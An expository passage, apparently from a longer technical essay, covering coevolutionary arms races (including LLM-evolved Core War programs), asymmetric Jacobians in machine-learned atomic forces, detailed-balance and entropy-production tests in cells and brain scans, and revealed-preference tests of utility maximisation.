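In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI language model, wrote new warriors and modified existing ones. The surviving warriors share a fixed reward at each moment in a battle, so the average score in a battle is always the same and can't show whether warriors are improving. The researchers tested the warriors against opponents that had no part in their evolution.

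They first evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. At least one evolved warrior could win or draw against each of 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but a single evolved warrior did so against only 27.9% on average. Training against one fixed opponent had mostly produced specialists.

They then ran 96 series of repeated rounds. In the full method, the model evolved each new warrior to beat all previous champions. In shorter-memory versions, it used only the latest few, or just the last one. They measured a warrior's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors it beat or tied. Average generality rose over the rounds for every length of memory. Some of this increase could come from the longer search, because each round started with the previous champions and improved on them.

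Cycles of three champions, in which each beat the next, were 77% less common when warriors trained against up to ten previous champions than when they trained against only the last one. This is partly a direct result of the training, because any such cycle requires at least one earlier champion to beat a later one, and training against earlier champions selects against that. The results against human-written warriors are better evidence of general ability. They also show that cycles and general progress can occur together, since generality rose even when warriors trained only against the last champion.

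Champions from separate series also became more alike in their results against human warriors, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this with the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. This convergence may mean that a few general strategies work against most opponents, but it was weak and did not appear in every series. Within a series, champions changed more slowly over time, but this was partly expected because each new opponent has less effect on the score as the list of opponents grows.

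### Conditions that favour general ability or cycling

The Avida and Core War results show that arms races can build general ability without direct selection for it. The robots without the extra test are a strong counterexample, since they kept adapting for 150,000 generations without lasting progress. Which outcome is more likely depends on the contest and the range of opponents.

General ability is more likely to grow if the same skill helps against many opponents. Better senses helped the Avida prey both to escape and to feed, so those senses would still be useful if the predators changed their behaviour. Cycling is more likely if each strategy has its own counter and a few mutations can bring back an old strategy. In Simione and Nolfi's four-strategy example, the two strategies in each population are genetically similar, which makes switching easy.

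A skill that works against every opponent may still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Such drawbacks probably explain why the bacteria escalated in rich liquid but not in soil. For the same reason, a population can lose an ability without any failure of selection if the opponents that made it worthwhile have gone.

A longer memory of past opponents reduces cycling but does not guarantee general ability. According to Simione and Nolfi, Nolfi and Floreano found in 1998 that robots trained against all earlier champions became better at beating those champions but were less effective overall than robots from ordinary coevolution. A large archive may contain many versions of the same few strategies, so training against it can produce specialists. Simione and Nolfi therefore grouped opponents by which robots could beat them and trained against the best opponent from each group. This produced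 better robots than choosing the opponents with the highest average scores.

Both sides must also have something to gain from improving. Brockhurst and colleagues expect less sustained coevolution if selection is much stronger on one side, as it often is between predators and prey, because a rabbit that loses a chase dies while the fox only misses a meal. Simione and Nolfi adjusted the robots' top speeds so that neither side could win completely. If every predator fails, or every prey gets caught immediately, small differences in skill no longer affect the score, so selection can't favor the more skilled robots.

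## Testing whether observed behaviour descends a hidden potential

For most of the processes described so far, the equations were known. Observers often have only a trained model they can query, a noisy recording, or a list of choices, and each allows a different test for a potential.

### Loop integrals and Jacobian asymmetry

If we can evaluate a vector field at any state, we can integrate it around a closed loop. If the integral differs from zero by more than numerical error, the field has no single-valued potential in the metric we used. An integral of zero does not prove that a potential exists, because contributions from different parts of the loop can cancel. For example, the integral of the field (0, x²) around a circle of radius R centred at (c, 0) is 2πcR², which is zero for every circle centred on the origin even though the field is not a gradient.

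Checking whether the Jacobian J is symmetric amounts to testing very small loops. Around a square with short sides of length ε in the directions of xᵢ and xⱼ, the loop integral is about ε²(∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ − ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ), which is zero if J is symmetric. Computing the full Jacobian takes a lot of computation for a model with thousands of variables, but a spot check can compare uᵀJv with vᵀJu for two random directions u and v. The two are equal if J is symmetric, and each requires only the change in the field along one direction.

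Small loops can still miss a rotation that a loop around a hole reveals, as with the angle field around the origin.

### Learned atomic forces

Chemists simulate materials by calculating the force on each atom and moving the atoms in tiny time steps. The true forces are minus the gradient of an energy. A neural network can predict this energy, and differentiating the prediction gives forces that are guaranteed to have a potential. Predicting the forces directly is typically two to three times faster but lacks this guarantee. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, examined the effects of directly predicted forces in simulations of liquid water.

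They measured asymmetry by the ratio

λ = ‖½(J − Jᵀ)‖ / ‖J‖,

where the size ‖·‖ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ratio is 0 for a gradient and 1 if J is purely antisymmetric. In the linear spiral, λ = w/√(a² + w²), which is the sine of the angle between the velocity and steepest descent.

The learned forces were all close to symmetric. λ was 0.004 for PET-NC (a network trained on water), 0.015 and 0.017 for the general-purpose models ORB and Equiformer, and 0.032 for an older design. But λ is an average, and for atoms far apart the antisymmetric part was almost as large as the whole interaction. The errors therefore matter most for slow motions that involve many atoms.

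In a simulation at constant energy, the temperature should fluctuate around a fixed value. With PET-NC, the water instead heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and with ORB it heated up about ten times faster.

A particle in a bowl shows how such a small asymmetry can do this. Suppose the particle moves without friction under the force (−x − κy, κx − y). If κ is small, anticlockwise orbits grow by a factor of about e^(πκ) per lap. With κ = 0.004, which gives the same λ as PET-NC, the orbit doubles in size after about 55 laps. If friction is instead so strong that velocity is proportional to force, the particle follows the linear spiral, which converges. The damage from an asymmetry therefore depends on whether the field determines the system's acceleration or its velocity.

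Simulators often control temperature with a thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' velocities. A local thermostat acts on each atom separately, while a global one rescales the total energy of motion. The coupling time is roughly how long the thermostat takes to act, so a shorter time means stronger control.

| Forces | Thermostat, coupling time in femtoseconds | Error in average temperature | Error for hydrogen | Error for oxygen |
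|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET-NC | local, 1,000 | +12.8 | +11.2 | +16.2 |
| PET-NC | local, 10 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| PET-NC | global, 10 | +0.3 | −4.4 | +9.9 |
| ORB | global, 10 | +1.0 | +36.2 | −70 |

The errors are in kelvin, relative to a target of 300 K. The strong local thermostat fixed the temperature but slowed diffusion about fivefold, which cancelled the speed advantage of direct forces. The global thermostat disturbed the motion less but left the two elements at different temperatures, which the average temperature alone would not have shown.

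Bigi and colleagues recommend models that predict both direct and energy-based forces. A simulation that used the energy-based forces at every eighth step gave results almost indistinguishable from one that used them at every step, and took about 20% longer than one that used only direct forces.

A test that takes less computation is to add up the forces on all the atoms. If the energy depends only on the atoms' relative positions, the forces must sum to zero. But passing this test is weak evidence of a potential. When Bigi and colleagues subtracted the total force from each direct prediction, the heating remained.

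Even if a force's Jacobian is exactly symmetric, the motion may not descend the potential. Without friction, for example, atoms conserve their total energy and keep moving.

### Detailed balance and entropy production

An observer who has only a noisy recording doesn't know the field, but can still detect rotation from the order of events. Suppose a system jumps from state i to state j at rate kᵢⱼ and spends a fraction πᵢ of its time in state i. Detailed balance requires πᵢkᵢⱼ = πⱼkⱼᵢ for every pair. If we multiply these equations around a loop, the fractions cancel. The product of the rates around every loop must therefore be the same in both directions, which is Kolmogorov's test. When it is, we can define a potential U by Uⱼ − Uᵢ = ln(kⱼᵢ/kᵢⱼ), and πᵢ is proportional to e^(−Uᵢ).

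A system with three states in a ring jumps forward at rate 2 and backward at rate 1 on each link. The product of the rates around the ring is 8 going forward and 1 going backward, so detailed balance fails. By symmetry, the system spends a third of its time in each state. Each link therefore averages ⅔ of a forward jump and ⅓ of a backward jump per unit of time, which gives a net probability current of ⅓.

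Entropy production combines the size of these currents with how one-sided the jumps are. For each link, we multiply the net current by the logarithm of the forward flow divided by the backward flow, and then add up the links:

3 × ⅓ × ln 2 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per unit of time.

This number measures how quickly a viewer could tell whether a recording of the system is playing forward or backward. Each forward jump doubles the odds that the recording is playing forward, and each backward jump halves them. Since forward jumps outnumber backward ones by one per unit of time on average, the odds typically reach about 1,000 to 1 after 10 units.

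Detailed balance can hold even when forward and backward rates differ. If the forward rates around a three-state cycle are 2, 2 and 1 and the corresponding backward rates are 1, 1 and 4, both products are 4. The system then spends 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 of its time in the states, with no net current.

A real recording is finite, so some imbalance will appear by chance. In the ring with rates 2 and 1, the net number of forward jumps exceeds zero by three standard deviations after about 81 jumps. With rates of 1.05 and 1, it takes about 15,000 jumps. An imbalance larger than chance would explain is therefore good evidence of circulation, but passing the test may only mean that the recording is too short.

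### Flagella, cilia and the brain

In *Broken detailed balance at mesoscopic scales in active biological systems*, Battle, Broedersz and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to microscope recordings of cells. They described each shape of a moving filament by a few numbers, divided the space of these numbers into boxes, and counted net transitions between neighbouring boxes. A beating flagellum from the alga *Chlamydomonas* was a clear case, since its shapes visibly repeat in a cycle.

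They then found net circulation in primary cilia, hair-like projections on kidney cells that seem to fluctuate at random. NWO-I's *Researchers find that the equilibrium of living cells is unsteady* (2016) describes this motion as cyclical. Transitions happen more often in one direction around a loop than in the other, though the motion need not have a regular period. This imbalance shows that thermal equilibrium alone cannot explain the motion.

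In *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain* (2020), Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues analysed scans of 590 healthy adults at rest and during seven tasks. The scans tracked blood oxygen, an indirect measure of neural activity, in 100 regions of the cortex. They used 176 measurements from each person in each condition, covering about two minutes. They grouped similar patterns of activity into eight states and estimated entropy production from the transitions between them.

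Estimated entropy production exceeded the level from randomly reordered data in every condition. It was about 20 times higher in a task that involved movement than at rest. It was also twice as high in the harder version of a memory task as in the easier one, although people responded equally often in both. This comparison is stronger evidence for an effect of mental effort than the comparisons between tasks, which also differ in movement and timing. But the experimenters set the order of stimuli and responses, which could account for some of the circulation.

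To see how circulation on this scale could arise, Lynn and colleagues simulated 100 on–off units with random, unequal connections. Circulation was weak at high noise, and clear loops appeared at lower noise. The connections stayed the same throughout, so entropy production doesn't directly measure their asymmetry. For a related network, Aguilera, De Martino and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Associative Memory Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* that detailed balance returns if the couplings between stored patterns are symmetric.

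*Large-scale cortical functional networks are organized in structured cycles* reports that later brain research found stronger violations on longer timescales and in older people. It is still unclear how the results of different methods relate. Together, they show only that the brain's recorded activity is not a reversible fluctuation in a fixed landscape, and they do not identify what, if anything, the brain optimizes.

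### Hidden variables and changing conditions

Suppose an observer of the ring with rates 2 and 1 cannot distinguish the second state from the third. The recording then alternates between two visible states. Every entry into a state is followed by an exit, so the recording shows no net current and is statistically the same forward and backward. The entropy production appears to be zero instead of 0.69.

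Merging states can only lower the true entropy production. If detailed balance is violated at a coarse scale, it is therefore also violated at the finer scale, but there can be currents at the finer scale even when detailed balance holds at the coarse one. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (2017) notes that some driven systems effectively regain detailed balance at large scales. *Broken Detailed Balance of Filament Dynamics in Active Networks* (2016) predicts that averaging over many filaments can also remove the signal of broken detailed balance, even if each filament circulates.

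Depending on which states are visible, the waiting time before a jump may differ between a sequence of states and its reverse. Martínez, Bisker and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents*, use such differences to detect irreversibility when no net current is visible.

The tests also assume a steady state, because a system that is still settling can move in only one direction while descending a potential, as a ball does when it rolls downhill. *Inferring cell state by quantitative motility analysis reveals a dynamic state system* reports that muscle stem cells broke detailed balance in how they moved, while fibroblasts and myoblasts did not. But the stem cells were becoming active during the experiment, so a one-way change could produce the same asymmetry as a cycle. Lynn and colleagues checked for this problem at rest and in one task,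 and found no significant change in how often each brain state occurred.

### Momentum

Momentum can be mistaken for a rotational force. On a plot of velocity against position, a particle in a bowl with friction and random thermal kicks tends to turn clockwise, because a positive velocity moves it to the right, where the force then lowers its velocity. Yet the particle is in thermal equilibrium. Reversing a recording of its motion also changes the sign of its velocity, so the plot still turns clockwise.

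To test for detailed balance, an observer must know which variables change sign when time runs backward. Fruchart and Vitelli give an extreme example in which a system can jump only one way around a ring of three states. It breaks detailed balance under the usual definition of time reversal, but satisfies it if time reversal is defined to also swap two of the states. An observer cannot tell from the recording alone which definition is physically correct.

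Gradient descent with momentum can cause the same false alarm if an observer treats the weights and their velocities as ordinary variables. For the particle, one solution is to record only positions, because in thermal equilibrium two position coordinates have no net circulation, even though each circulates with its own velocity.

### Uneven noise and the choice of metric

Two variables that descend the same potential can circulate if one receives more noise than the other. Suppose the potential is x² − xy + y² and the noise strengths are D₁ for x and D₂ for y, where strength D adds a variance of 2D per unit of time. The average angular momentum is then ½(D₁ − D₂), which is zero only if the strengths are equal.

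For constant, independent noise, Fruchart and Vitelli show that detailed balance requires

Dⱼ ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ = Dᵢ ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ.

Detailed balance tests for symmetry in a metric that weights a squared change in xᵢ by 1/Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the noise strength in xᵢ. It therefore tests for a gradient in that metric, not in the Euclidean one. Uneven noise can make an asymmetric system pass this test or a symmetric one fail it. If y affects x three times as strongly as x affects y, detailed balance holds when the noise is three times as strong in x as in y. But no choice of noise strengths can produce detailed balance if the two effects have opposite signs, as in the two-player spiral.

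If the test allows any metric, passing it shows only that some function decreases steadily as the system evolves. Closed orbits still rule out gradient descent under any smooth metric, as do complex eigenvalues at an equilibrium.

### Landscapes drawn from steady states

Researchers often draw a landscape by plotting −ln p, where p is the steady-state probability of each state, so that common states lie in valleys. Any system with a steady state has such a landscape, whether or not its dynamics descend a potential. For example, the ring with rates 2 and 1 has a flat landscape but keeps circulating.

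Adding equal noise of strength D to both variables of the linear spiral gives the landscape ar²/(2D), which does not depend on the rotation speed w. Snapshots of many such systems would therefore look the same with and without rotation. The entropy production, 2w²/a, does depend on w, but measuring it requires knowing the order of events.

The landscape can still be useful because, according to Fruchart and Vitelli, it approximates a quasipotential when the noise is weak. The quasipotential determines how often noise carries the system from one valley to another and, where it is smooth, never rises along the noise-free motion. For the earlier non-normal field x′ = −x + 4y, y′ = −y, with equal noise in x and y, the landscape is exactly proportional to (x − 2y)² + 5y², the Lyapunov function that Suda's formula gave.

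Noise that varies from place to place can create valleys in the landscape even without a force. Suppose no force acts on a particle in a closed box, and the size of each random step depends on where the step starts. If the diffusion coefficient D is twice as large in the left half as in the right, the particle spends two thirds of its time on the right. The landscape has a valley there, and detailed balance holds, but nothing pulls the particle to the right. In the networks that Aguilera and colleagues study, noise is weaker when most neurons are firmly on or off. This makes memories look like deeper valleys than the noise-free motion would suggest.

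### Choices and utility functions

Economists face a related problem when they see people's purchases but not their preferences. If a consumer maximizes one utility function, their purchases must satisfy the Slutsky symmetry condition.

Let xᵢ be the amount of good i that the consumer buys at prices p and income m. If the price of good j rises slightly, the consumer needs xⱼ times the increase to afford the same purchases as before. With that compensation, purchases of good i change at the rate

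Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂m.

Let e(p) be the lowest cost of keeping the consumer at a fixed utility. Its slope with respect to pᵢ is xᵢ, because a small price increase raises the consumer's cost by the increase times the quantity they buy. So Sᵢⱼ is a second derivative of e, and the Slutsky matrix S must be symmetric. Here e serves as a potential for purchases, with prices as the state.

If the Slutsky matrix S is not symmetric, we can take prices around a loop, compensate the consumer at each small step, and return to the original prices with a different income. With only two goods, the budget constraint makes S symmetric, so this cannot happen. A utility maximizer's S must also be negative semidefinite, which implies that a compensated price rise never increases purchases of the same good. Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1971 that symmetry and negative semidefiniteness are enough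 for a utility function to exist, given some technical assumptions about demand.

The Slutsky test requires knowing how demand responds to every small change in price and income. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem applies to a finite list of purchases. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another costs no more, the purchase reveals that they like the first at least as much. If the other costs strictly less, they must prefer the first, assuming that they always want more of something. The theorem implies that some utility function fits all the purchases if and only if these comparisons never form a cycle that includes a strict preference. Whenever such a function exists, it can be chosen to be increasing and concave.

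Suppose a shopper spends 5 on each of two days. Apples cost 1 and pears 2 on the first day, and the prices are reversed on the second.

| | First day | Second day | One utility function fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper A | 1 apple, 2 pears | 2 apples, 1 pear | no |
| Shopper B | 3 apples, 1 pear | 1 apple, 3 pears | yes |

On each day, shopper A could have bought the other day's bundle for 4, so A's purchases reveal a strict preference for each bundle over the other. Shopper B could not afford the other day's bundle on either day, so B's purchases reveal no conflict.

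This test can be easy to pass. If a shopper picked a random point on each day's budget line, the two purchases would conflict only one time in nine. If prices stayed the same and income rose each day, any purchases that used the whole budget would pass. A pass is therefore informative only if random purchases would often fail. Even then, it does not show that the shopper calculates or represents a utility.

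If the prices and budgets are correct, a failure shows that no single fixed utility function explains the purchases. The shopper may have made only a small mistake, or their tastes may have changed between purchases. Afriat later proposed measuring the size of a failure by how far we must shrink the budgets before the conflict disappears, which for shopper A is 20%.

Another possibility is that more than one person is choosing. In 1998, Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori reported that the spending of Canadian couples violated Slutsky symmetry, while that of single people did not. In their model, a couple maximizes a weighted sum of two utilities, but the weights can change with prices and income. A couple can therefore spend efficiently at any given prices and income and still fail the test for a single utility function.
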